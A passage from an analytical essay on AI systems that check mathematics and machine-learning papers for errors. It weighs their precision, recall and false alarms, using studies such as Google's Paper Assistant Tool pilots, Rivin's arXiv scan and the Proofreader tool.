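The sample also makes substantive mistakes look more common than they are. The researchers drew the 60 papers only from the 680 or so, out of 2,500, in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as substantive. In the other 1,820, the checker labelled every objection minor. Between 10% and 13% of the objections labelled minor in the sample turned out to be substantive, depending on how many of the false alarms had that label. If the same share holds in the other papers, about 15% to 17% of all the scan's objections are real and substantive. The precision of 83% could also be higher or lower in those papers.

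### How well the severity labels worked

For the 263 confirmed mistakes, the labels of the checker and the human reviewers can be compared directly.

| | Reviewer: substantive | Reviewer: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The two agreed on 86% of the mistakes. The checker's label identified 62 of the 86 substantive mistakes (72%), so a reader who opened only the objections with that label would miss the other 24.

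The table leaves out the 53 false alarms, and the study does not give their labels. The reader opens 76 objections to find the 62 substantive mistakes if the checker labelled none of the false alarms substantive, and 129 if it labelled them all substantive. Finding each substantive mistake therefore takes between 25 and 42 minutes, compared with 73 minutes for someone who reads the whole list, so the labels save a lot of time even in the worse case. If the reader goes on to the objections labelled minor, each further substantive mistake takes between 156 and 200 minutes to find.

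One paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (roughly, the matrix counterpart of non-negative numbers) is always positive semidefinite, which is false in general. The checker rated the mistake minor, while the reviewer considered it substantive. This disagreement is easy to understand, because how much such a mistake matters depends on how the rest of the paper uses the claim, and that takes longer to work out than whether the claim is false.

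Judging severity can also require new mathematics. One theorem stated that a type of neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs if each of its component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. The checker objected to a step in the proof, but the theorem could still have been true. The reviewer showed that it was false using two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. The reviewer chose a layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The network's output pools the numbers from before and after the layer, so both graphs produce 0, 1, 2 and 3.

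Scanning only main results could raise the share of objections that are substantive. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, similarly takes its research problems only from abstracts, so that they reflect the papers' central contributions. But the scan must still cover the proofs of the main results, even when they are in an appendix. In a paper on optimal control, the GPT-5 checker found an invalid step in an appendix. The step relied on a probability density for a policy, but that density does not exist because the policy always chooses a single action. According to the reviewer, this invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

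### From objections to an error count

The researchers measured recall on five of their own papers. They made three copies of each paper, planted six mistakes in every copy, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60% of the 90 mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on cross-references, at 54%.

Precision and recall together turn a count of objections into an estimate of the number of real mistakes:

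real mistakes ≈ objections × precision/recall.

With 4.66 objections per paper, a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.6, each paper has an estimated average of about 6.5 real mistakes. The missed mistakes outnumber the false alarms, so the raw count is probably too low. The estimate is rough because the recall comes from planted mistakes, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the precision comes from a selected sample.

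The scan's best-known result is that the average number of objections per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, an article by the news agency Qazinform, reported these figures as numbers of errors. It gave a general warning about false positives but left out the checker's precision. If precision stayed at 83%, confirmed mistakes rose from about 3.2 to 4.9 per paper. False alarms could explain the whole rise only if precision had fallen to about 54% by 2025. The study does not give precision by year, but such a large fall seems unlikely. Longer papers don't explain the whole rise either, because the number of objections also grew when the checker read only the first ten pages.

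Many of the false alarms came from converting page images into text. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root, so the checker read a correct rate of 1/√n as 1/n and reported an error. In another it lost the indentation of an algorithm, and the checker attached an "else" to the wrong condition. The researchers found such cases fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, so dismissing them takes little time. Unusual notation caused other false alarms. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that it was not one, perhaps because other papers use the letter for something else. A reader has to find the definition to dismiss that objection.

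### Rivin's error rates

Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, scanned mathematics papers on arXiv with a system developed with the help of GPT-5 and Claude. The system's verdicts include "paper wrong, model correct", "paper incomplete, model correct" and "both wrong", which suggests that it writes its own proof of a result and compares it with the paper's.

| Field | Papers | Papers with reported errors | Rate |
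|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

The study does not give the number of these 4,917 reports that a person examined or the number that proved right, so their precision is unknown. Rivin does write that being a mathematician made it easier to validate the system's output, and that the system also found errors in Rivin's own papers.

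Suppose the system flags a share d of the flawed papers and a share a of the sound ones, and that x is the share of papers that are flawed. Then

reported rate = dx + a(1 − x), so x = (reported rate − a)/(d − a).

The table applies this to dynamical systems, assuming that the AI flags 60% of flawed papers and identifies a real error in each of those.

| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Real errors among the 2,347 reports | Precision | Papers that are flawed |
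|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,347 | 100% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 85% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 1,433 | 61% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 336 | 14% | 2.7% |

The same reported rate of 11.4% is compatible with nearly a fifth of the papers being flawed, or with almost none.

A published false-alarm rate is useful only if its denominator is clear. The Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for errors in research papers, has a false-alarm rate of about ten percent, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which cites a report in *Nature*. If ten percent of the project's objections are false, its precision is 90 percent. If ten percent of sound papers draw a false alarm, its precision could be as low as the figure in the last row of the table.

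False alarms could also distort the comparison between fields. Suppose that Rivin's system wrongly flags 10% of sound papers in dynamical systems and 5% in category theory. Then the shares of papers that are actually flawed are nearly equal, at 2.7% and 2.1%, although the reported rates differ by a factor of almost two. There is some reason to suspect such a difference in false alarms. Rivin reports that the model got 8.5% of the theorems in category theory wrong and did worse in other fields, and suggests that results in category theory are easier to analyse automatically. A system that makes more mistakes in a field may well raise more false alarms there too.

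The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's abstract gives the total as over 37,000 papers and its conclusion as over 65,000, while the table adds up to 48,996. The abstract Rivin posted with the arXiv listing reports a 0% error rate for 93 category theory papers, and parts of the paper still discuss that zero. The listing puts the rate for geometric topology at 6.5% of 13,209 papers rather than 3.6% of 446.

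### Errors attributed to Euler

The system reported errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler. Its verdict was "paper wrong, model correct" for two, "paper incomplete, model correct" for one, and "both wrong" for the other four, which means that by its own account its mathematics was wrong too. It may still have been right that Euler made mistakes in those four papers, but someone would have to check.

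One of the "both wrong" cases shows why. It concerns a statement by Euler about when a sum of powers of x has a finite expression. The proposed counterexample uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, for which

1 + x + x³ + x⁴ + x⁶ + x⁷ + … = (1 + x)/(1 − x³).

The formula is correct, but Rivin also says that the gaps between the exponents are unbounded, when they alternate between 1 and 2. The example may still refute what Euler wrote, for instance if Euler required the exponents to be evenly spaced. Rivin does not quote Euler's statement, so a reader has to look it up. Even then, a slip could be the translator's, because Euler wrote mostly in Latin and the scanned papers have English or German titles.

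The system also criticised a paper by Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet on prime numbers in arithmetic progressions, whose theorem generalises the first section's statement about remainders of 1. It complained that the paper states certain standard relations without proof and doesn't show that some infinite products converge, which many readers would call nitpicks. It also alleged a critical error in the argument that a certain quantity is never zero, but found that its own proof failed at the same point. Rivin notes that the theorem remains valid.

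Writing an independent proof could in principle make a critic more reliable by giving it something to compare with the paper. But models sometimes produce supposed proofs of false statements, and *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test, BrokenArXiv, that measures how often this happens. If a critic writes a flawed proof of a result that contradicts a correct paper, the comparison produces a false alarm that is slow to dismiss because it comes with a detailed argument.

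### Errors that experts confirmed

Expert confirmation is available for a much smaller collection of research papers. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, their system that votes on each objection, on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision.

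This pattern may be common in mathematics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a non-mathematician's essay based on anecdotes about mistakes in proofs, concludes that the results usually hold even when the proofs are wrong. A reader who only wants to use a theorem can therefore often ignore a confirmed error in its proof, unlike one who wants to adapt the method.

A paper that passes a bulk scan without any objection may still be flawed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture from 2022, in which OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. In a draft on the Manin constant, a quantity from number theory, twelve rounds of checks with other AI systems found no error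 before OSVerify found one that affected three places.

These cases show that OSVerify can find real errors in research mathematics, but not how precise it is. Nie and colleagues count the papers with confirmed mistakes but not the objections that experts rejected. The experts had an easy job if OSVerify raised two objections to each preprint, but they may have spent days on false alarms if it raised forty.

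### Who has to answer an objection

The GPT-5 checker raised 53 false alarms in the 60 papers that the researchers examined, nearly one per paper. If false alarms fall on papers at random, about 59% of papers get at least one, so a scanner that published its raw output would wrongly criticise most papers. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*, a summary of a *Nature* article, reports that some researchers worry about such false positives and the damage to reputations.

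*To Err Is Human* paraphrases the flawed passages and doesn't name the papers. No author has to defend a paper in public, but readers who rely on one of these papers don't learn about the mistake. Rivin names works by Euler and Dirichlet, who cannot reply. Rivin also mentions errors in papers by living Fields medalists but doesn't name the papers or describe the errors, so the medalists have nothing specific to answer.

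Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found mistakes in papers that leading mathematics journals had published or were considering, and that the authors revised the papers. This is the best documented response from authors. A revision is good evidence that an objection was worth raising, although an author may also reword a correct passage to satisfy a critic. A missing reply doesn't show that an objection was false, because the author may be unwilling to respond.

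Conference organisers have also had to respond to a bulk scan, though it checked references rather than proofs. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS and published a list of 100 citations, from about 50 papers, that it had confirmed were invented. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that determining the implications would take significantly more effort, and that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Confirming that a citation is invented is relatively easy, but GPTZero left others to work out whether the invented citations mattered.

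The same question arises when a journal decides how to handle a confirmed flaw. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz, a researcher behind another scan of references, suggests correcting rather than retracting papers with one or two incidental invented references. Such papers made up 91% of the problematic papers in that scan. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, said that confidence in the findings depends less on the headline number than on factors such as how the researchers designed and validated the AI system.

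One reason to ask authors to check objections is that they know their papers and can often dismiss a false alarm faster than a stranger. Suppose an author needs 5 minutes per objection and an outside expert needs 20. Checking all the objections from the 2,500 AI papers would then take authors about 970 hours in total and outsiders about 3,900. But the authors did not ask for the scan, and many may have moved on to other work. Public accusations also press them to answer every objection, however trivial. Private reports avoid that pressure, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool sends such reports before submission, when an author can still correct the paper easily.

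## Google's Paper Assistant Tool at two conferences

In November 2025, Google offered reports from its Paper Assistant Tool to authors submitting to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In January 2026 it did the same for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Participation was voluntary, and only the authors, not the referees, saw the reports. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and reports a test on papers with known errors and a survey of authors who used it. After trials at two more conferences, Google released the tool to the public in October 2026 as Deep Review. By then the trials had covered more than 15,000 manuscripts (Buntz, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*,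 2026).

The STOC version looked only for mathematical errors. The ICML version, which also criticises experiments, works in four steps:

1. A model called the segmenter divides the paper into segments, each a set of pages on one theme. Segments can overlap and their pages need not be consecutive, so a lemma and its proof in the appendix can share a segment.
2. The segmenter gives each segment a computing budget, with more for dense or difficult material.
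3. Review agents check the segments in depth. Each agent has the whole paper in view but concentrates on its own segment.
4. A synthesis agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs that an agent has made something up, such as a paper or theorem that doesn't exist.

The web search can remove only some false alarms. If an agent claims that a lemma contradicts a published theorem, a search can show whether that theorem exists, but not whether the agent has misunderstood the lemma's proof. After the pilots, Jayaram and colleagues listed three frequent complaints from authors: mistakes about dates and recent work, misread PDF files, and false claims that a proof or argument was wrong. They write that better search and file reading have fixed the first two, but the false claims about proofs remain. These claims also take authors longer to check than a wrong date,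 which they can dismiss at a glance.

### A hundred issues for one critical error

Jayaram and colleagues argue against the simpler design of running a model on the whole paper many times and pooling the results. In their example, each run reports ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, so ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to read for one critical error.

The person can expect the ten runs to find the error once on average, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the person spends 33 hours reading the whole list, at 20 minutes an issue, and finds nothing critical.

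The example also makes repetition look worse than it is. A single run produces ten issues and, on average, a tenth of a critical error, which is the same ratio of 100 issues per error. The effect of more runs on this ratio depends on how much their findings overlap.

| | Different issues to read | Chance of finding the critical error | Issues read per critical error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10 | 10% | 100 |
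| Ten independent runs, other issues never repeat | 100 | 65% | 154 |
| Ten independent runs, other issues come from a pool of 40 | 38 | 65% | 59 |
| Ten identical runs | 10 | 10% | 100 |

In the second row, the ratio gets worse because finding the same critical error twice doesn't help. In the third, the runs also repeat their false alarms and nitpicks, so ten runs are more efficient than one once somebody has merged the duplicates. The argument is therefore strongest against handing a person the raw output of every run. The synthesis agent merges duplicates as part of its work, and a developer could add that step to plain repetition.

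Jayaram and colleagues have another objection to repetition, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. Checking a hard proof takes a lot of reasoning, and a model can do only so much in one run. Without coordination, all ten runs may concentrate on the same part of the paper and leave the rest unchecked. An error in a neglected appendix then has much less than a 65% chance of being found.

### The test on papers with known errors

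Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a benchmark of papers whose errors led to corrections or retractions. The papers contain 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and the tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The pilots had used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so authors at the two conferences may have received weaker reports.

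In a paper on a class of infinite-dimensional spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that certain maps are completely contractive (roughly, that they never stretch distances, even when applied to every entry of a matrix). The tool constructed a counterexample to this claim, which invalidates the paper's main theorem. An author can check a counterexample like this quickly, as with 21 in the proof about primes.

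The test measures only recall. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many issues the tool raised or how many were correct, although their argument against repetition is about precision. Every paper in the test is flawed, so the test also can't show how often the tool objects to a sound proof. A model judged whether each report contained the known error, and one of the researchers audited every decision. The model accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. The benchmark's original grader was stricter, so the results aren't comparable with the 21.1% that the best system scored in the original study.

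The researchers also did not compare the tool with plain repetition, which they argue against. If each call had an independent 55.2% chance of finding each error, two pooled calls would find 80% of the errors and three would find 91%, slightly more than the tool found. The true figures would be lower because real calls miss many of the same errors, as the tests of pooling on refereed proofs showed. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing up the paper and how much from using more computation.

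Because the sample has only 29 errors, the tool's recall on similar papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The synthesis agent can also search the web, where corrections and retraction notices are often public, and Jayaram and colleagues don't say whether they prevented the agent from finding them.

They conclude from the single call's result that running one call on every arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before submission. That is true only if each paper's authors had picked the right issue out of the list they received. At ten issues per call, the figure in the researchers' example, running the tool on the 284,486 papers submitted in 2025 would have produced about 2.8 million issues. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take about 950,000 hours, or a little over three hours per paper, which many authors might accept for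 their own work.

### What authors reported

The two pilots produced reports on more than 4,700 submissions, about 4,500 of them at ICML. Jayaram and colleagues give these survey results.

| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Clarity or readability improved | 85.1% | 87.0% |
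| Found the feedback mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool identified substantive theory gaps | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments as a result | – | 31% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 41% of the STOC respondents and at least 27% of the ICML respondents would use the tool again even though they did not find its feedback mostly grounded. Jayaram and colleagues call it a strong positive result that over half of respondents found the feedback mostly or all grounded, but more than a third at each conference did not.

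These answers don't give the tool's precision. One author might call a report mostly grounded if six of its ten objections are right, while another might expect nine. The answers also depend on the author's judgment, so a real flaw that the author wrongly dismisses counts as ungrounded. *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, in which Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues announced the ICML trial, calls the tool a "high-precision filter" but warns that it may flag correct statements as errors. The NeurIPS announcement repeats the phrase, and the ICLR 2027 announcement omits it.

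The lower figure for groundedness at STOC may arise because papers in theoretical computer science often use standard and "folklore" results, which specialists know but seldom write down. STOC's *Experimental Program* warned authors that the model lacked knowledge of these results and might object to passages that rely on them. A specialist would call such an objection a false alarm, but a newcomer to the field might be glad to have the missing reference added.

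The theory gaps in the table are significant errors in theoretical results that took the author more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues think these gaps were more common at ICML because its papers may be less rigorous than STOC's. One author reported a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and required changing or adding seven or eight pages. Another needed two hours to write up an easy fix.

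*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives the 35.4% figure only for authors whose papers contain theory. Qazinform later reported it without its conditions, as the share of all 733 researchers for whom the tool had identified errors, a description that would include typos.

The retrospective and the later paper also report different figures for how helpful the feedback was. In the retrospective, 73.3% of 869 responses rated it very or mostly helpful, while the paper reports 90.7% of 733 responses. Leaving out 136 responses can't explain the difference if everyone answered the question, because the paper's figure amounts to about 665 people and the retrospective's to only about 637. The higher figure may include a wider range of answers. Even the lower figure is higher than one for GPT-4, a much older model. According to *The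 Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in reviewing, 57.4% of 308 researchers rated GPT-4's feedback as helpful or very helpful.

### Why an author may value an unreliable report

Authors know their own proofs, so they can dismiss many false alarms quickly. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, write that the STOC authors could easily tell helpful comments from invented ones and ignored the latter. The surveys' published results don't include how long this took.

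Suppose a report contains 20 objections and an author needs 5 minutes to check each, or 100 minutes in all. If 11.6% of reports contain a substantive theory gap, as at STOC, authors spend about 14 hours checking per gap, compared with under five hours at the ICML rate of 35.4%. If theory gaps were all that mattered, an author willing to spend 400 minutes to have an error repaired would find the report worth checking at ICML but not at STOC.

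At least 85% of the STOC respondents would use the tool again even though it had found no such gap in their papers. Some of them must have valued its smaller corrections. It often found missing absolute values, reversed inequalities and off-by-one errors. Acting on such nitpicks spares later readers some confusion.

A false alarm can also be useful to an author. The ICML announcement advises authors who disagree with a comment to ask themselves why, and perhaps to add a justification so that a referee doesn't raise the same criticism. If the tool misreads a step, a tired referee may misread it too, and one more sentence could prevent that. But a proof that answers every possible misunderstanding becomes long and hard to follow.

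Authors also learn something when every serious objection turns out to be false. Suppose one submission in five has a serious error and the tool finds 60% of such errors. An author who checks the whole report and finds nothing serious can lower their estimate of the chance of a serious error from 20% to about 9%. That reassurance is useful shortly before a deadline, however many false alarms the author had to read.

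### Who answered the surveys

Authors chose whether to use the tool and then whether to answer the survey. At STOC the first choice excluded few people, because authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial, according to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff. At ICML the survey received only about one response for every six papers. Authors had a good reason to answer if the tool had saved them from a serious error, but may not have bothered if they had skimmed a useless report.

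The effect could be large. If authors with a substantive theory gap were three times as likely to answer as other authors, the 35.4% at ICML would correspond to about 15% of all users with theory in their papers, and the 11.6% at STOC to about 4%. The bias could also run the other way, since annoyed users often complain. Who chose to answer also affects the survey results on groundedness. If authors who received bad reports stayed silent, the tool's feedback was less accurate than the surveys suggest.

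Willingness to use the tool again is also a weak test because the reports were free. An author who says yes can still ignore the next report. It would be more useful to know how many authors would pay for a report, or how many read theirs to the end.

Later surveys have added little so far. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, offered authors an updated version in the spring of 2026. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, say it has better search, to check facts and reduce invented claims. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, write that 54.4% of the NeurIPS respondents reported "an improvement in performance", but don't say what the respondents were comparing it with.

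### The same report in a referee's hands

A referee starts without the author's knowledge of the proof, so before dismissing an objection to one lemma, they may have to work out what the lemma is for and what the author assumed ten pages earlier. The table compares how long an author and an outside expert would take to check an invented report with 20 objections, using the earlier guesses of 5 minutes per objection for the author and 20 for the expert.

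| | Author | Referee |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the whole report | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Checking per theory gap, at the STOC rate | 14 hours | 57 hours |
| Checking per theory gap, at the ICML rate | 5 hours | 19 hours |

The referee also gains less than the author from a confirmed error. An author who repairs a gap improves the paper and avoids an embarrassing rejection. A referee who confirms the gap can better support a recommendation, but doesn't need to know about typos and may not need to know about the gap if the paper is already weak for other reasons.

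Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They write that a reviewer who uses AI may have to turn from verifying the paper to verifying the AI's criticism, and must still look for errors the AI missed. They also expect some reviewers to hide their use of AI and defend a wrong objection to protect their authority, so they suggest letting authors mark points in a review as invented.

The comparison favours the tool more if the referee would otherwise check every line, which can take days for a dense proof. However, Jayaram and colleagues note that referees rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions completely. For a referee who would not check every line, reading the report is extra work, although it may help them focus a few hours of checking on the places that need it.

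Referees may benefit without seeing any AI report if authors have already fixed their mistakes. Nika Haghtalab, a NeurIPS program chair, told Buntz that feedback before submission can help authors address weaknesses while preserving reviewers' time. But Jayaram and colleagues point out that removing obvious mistakes makes a weak paper look stronger, so referees have to work harder to recognise it.

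If a referee passes on the AI's objections unchecked, the author again has to sort them, and must also reply to the false alarms, which authors in Google's pilots could simply delete. Maria Fusaro, an Italian kidney specialist, complains in TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* that AI-written reviews are full of remarks that are often irrelevant, and that following them makes papers hard for doctors to read. Fusaro and the epidemiologist Giovanni Tripepi once received two identical reviews of the same paper. After Tripepi complained, the editor discarded both and looked for new reviewers.

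### Referees' and editors' experience

The largest trial with referees was at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system on GPT-5 (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). It examined each paper in five stages, one of which checked equations and proofs and could run code, then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews gave no scores and cost less than a dollar per paper.

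Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people who oversee reviewers. Respondents rated statements about AI or human reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the difference between the average ratings.

| Statement about the review | AI rating minus human rating, in the AI's favour |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
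| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Contained wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

The AI reviews were thus better at finding errors but worse on false alarms and nitpicks, as one would expect from a critic that objects readily. In written comments, respondents complained that the reviews were too long and created extra mental work for authors and other reviewers. They also found it hard to tell which issues mattered most.

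Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and their supervisors, as the difference in checking effort would suggest. Among reviewers and their supervisors, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% reported that it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If reading and checking an AI review takes an hour, each changed evaluation takes more than seven hours of work. An AI review can still make an evaluation better founded without changing it, and the people who chose to answer may not be typical of the committee.

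Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by planting errors in published papers. It found 76.4% of the correctness errors, compared with 61.1% for a single prompt, but they did not measure precision. Merging reports, which Google's tool also does, can save the reader time by shortening the list of problems, but it can also drop real ones. In this test, the stage that examined a paper's significance found 82 of 154 planted weaknesses in significance, but the final reviews included only 69.

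In October 2026, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* compared reviews by well-paid experts with AI reviews of the same papers. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The papers ranged from statistical to purely qualitative work. The editors ranked the reviews' overall quality, which is quicker than checking whether each objection is true. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of AI and human reviews, both at medical journals, whose results conflict with each other.

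The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal still forbid referees to use AI, partly because uploading a manuscript may breach confidentiality, as Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*.

Google is nevertheless moving from helping authors to helping referees. In October 2026 its laboratory DeepMind and the publisher Springer Nature announced that they were developing an assistant for peer reviewers. According to *AI同行评审即将登场* (冯, 2026), the assistant draws on Google's experience with Deep Review and is meant to point reviewers to passages that may need attention. Whether it saves them time will depend on how many of those passages turn out to be fine. An experiment at NeurIPS could provide some evidence. Reviewers who agree to take part work under different conditions, two of which provide a language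 model with differing amounts of guidance, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers also log every exchange between reviewer and model, so they could see how often reviewers follow up an objection and then drop it.

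## Objections that can be checked before a person reads them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Each withdrawn manuscript now carries a notice explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

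Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The objection concerned one sign in one argument, so anyone who doubted it could work out the sign again. OpenAI could also trace which other manuscripts used the faulty construction.

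Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, received a very different kind of objection when she asked the chatbot GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. In an article that the Australian Computer Society republished (ACS, 2026), she reports that it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it as a proof without a complete expert audit. The part she quotes doesn't specify a faulty step. Lee doesn't identify the paper or give the chatbot's full answer, so the chatbot may have named a step that she left out. Readers can't check the objection as published, and the advice would apply to any unrefereed proof, whether or not it is correct.

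Mathematicians had little time for a search. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one with a formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

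### What a location and a counterexample save

Suppose a proof has 200 steps that take 5 minutes each to check, and a critic writes only that the proof is wrong. If there is one error at a random place, a reader who starts at the beginning finds it after about 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. If the proof is sound, the reader needs nearly 17 hours to check all 200 steps and dismiss the objection. At a precision of one half, the formula from the first section gives about 25 hours of checking per confirmed error. If the critic names the step and the reader needs 20 minutes to study it in context, the time per confirmed error falls to 40 minutes.

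A verdict that doesn't locate the error can still be useful if the critic is known to reject flawed papers more often than sound ones. A reader could then check the rejected papers first. But knowing the critic's reliability requires measuring its verdicts on many papers, and Lee reports a single answer.

Giving a reason for an objection also saves the reader time. In the flawed proof about primes, a critic that names only the step from N to r leaves the reader to work out what is wrong with it. The step is invalid because two primes with remainder 3 multiply to a number with remainder 1, so N may have no prime factor of the required kind. The counterexample 21 = 3 × 7 is even quicker to check, and a program can do it.

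However, a program cannot easily tell whether a counterexample is relevant. It can verify that 261 = 9 × 29 just as quickly, even though the objection about 261 is a false alarm. A critic should therefore quote the exact claim that its counterexample refutes, so that the reader only has to compare the quotation with the proof.

If a proposed counterexample fails, a program can discard it before anyone sees it, but the suspicion behind it may still be right. For example, a critic might have good reasons to doubt the step from N to r but offer 65 = 5 × 13, which doesn't refute that step.

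### A defender and an arbiter

Ward, in *Proofreader* (2026), describes an open-source tool that tests objections before an author reads them. Bryan Ward, of Vanderbilt University, developed it for papers on real-time systems, which are computer systems that must finish their tasks by fixed deadlines. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, a program in which one AI agent can start others that do not see its conversation. A full check goes through five stages:

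1. An agent reads the whole paper, lists its claims, and scores which results need close scrutiny.
2. The same agent audits the proof of each selected result. It judges separately whether the result is true and whether the proof establishes it, and it may sketch a counterexample.
3. If there is a sketch, a new agent receives only the sketch and the statement of the result. It writes and runs Python programs until it has a concrete counterexample or reaches its budget.
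4. Another new agent plays the paper's author and defends the result as strongly as it legitimately can. It sees the audit's conclusion but not the detailed reasoning. It classifies each objection as valid, mistaken, or repairable by a small clarification.
5. A third new agent, the arbiter, reads the audit, the counterexample report and the defence. It rules each objection a true positive, a false positive or unresolved.

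By default, the author sees only the true positives and the unresolved objections. The meta-verifier that DeepSeek used in training also judged whether reported flaws were real, but without reading a defence.

Separating the agents is meant to stop one agent's mistake from spreading to the next. An agent that has read a long account of why a proof fails may keep looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. The separation is incomplete, though, because the arbiter reads the audit and can still be misled by how the audit presents the problem.

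The audit also filters objections about missing explanations. Before reporting a gap, it checks whether the step appears in a companion report, whether it follows from a standard result, and whether leaving it out has any logical consequence. Ward found that objections to legitimate omissions were the most common false alarms when he screened published papers.

On the proof about primes, the defender should be able to answer the false alarm about 261 by pointing out that N only needs to have a prime factor. It would probably class the missing explanation of why no listed prime divides N as repairable by a clarification. The audit gives separate verdicts on the theorem and the proof because a theorem can be true even when its proof is wrong, as in this case. There are infinitely many primes with remainder 1, so the search for a counterexample to the theorem must fail. When a search fails,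 Proofreader marks the result as likely true with an unsound proof, and repeats the audit with a focus on the invalid step. The search would find 21 only if the paper stated the faulty step as a separate lemma. If a theorem is false but its smallest counterexample is too large for the search budget, Proofreader would wrongly mark it the same way, as if only the proof needed repair.

### One confirmed error and no false-alarm rate

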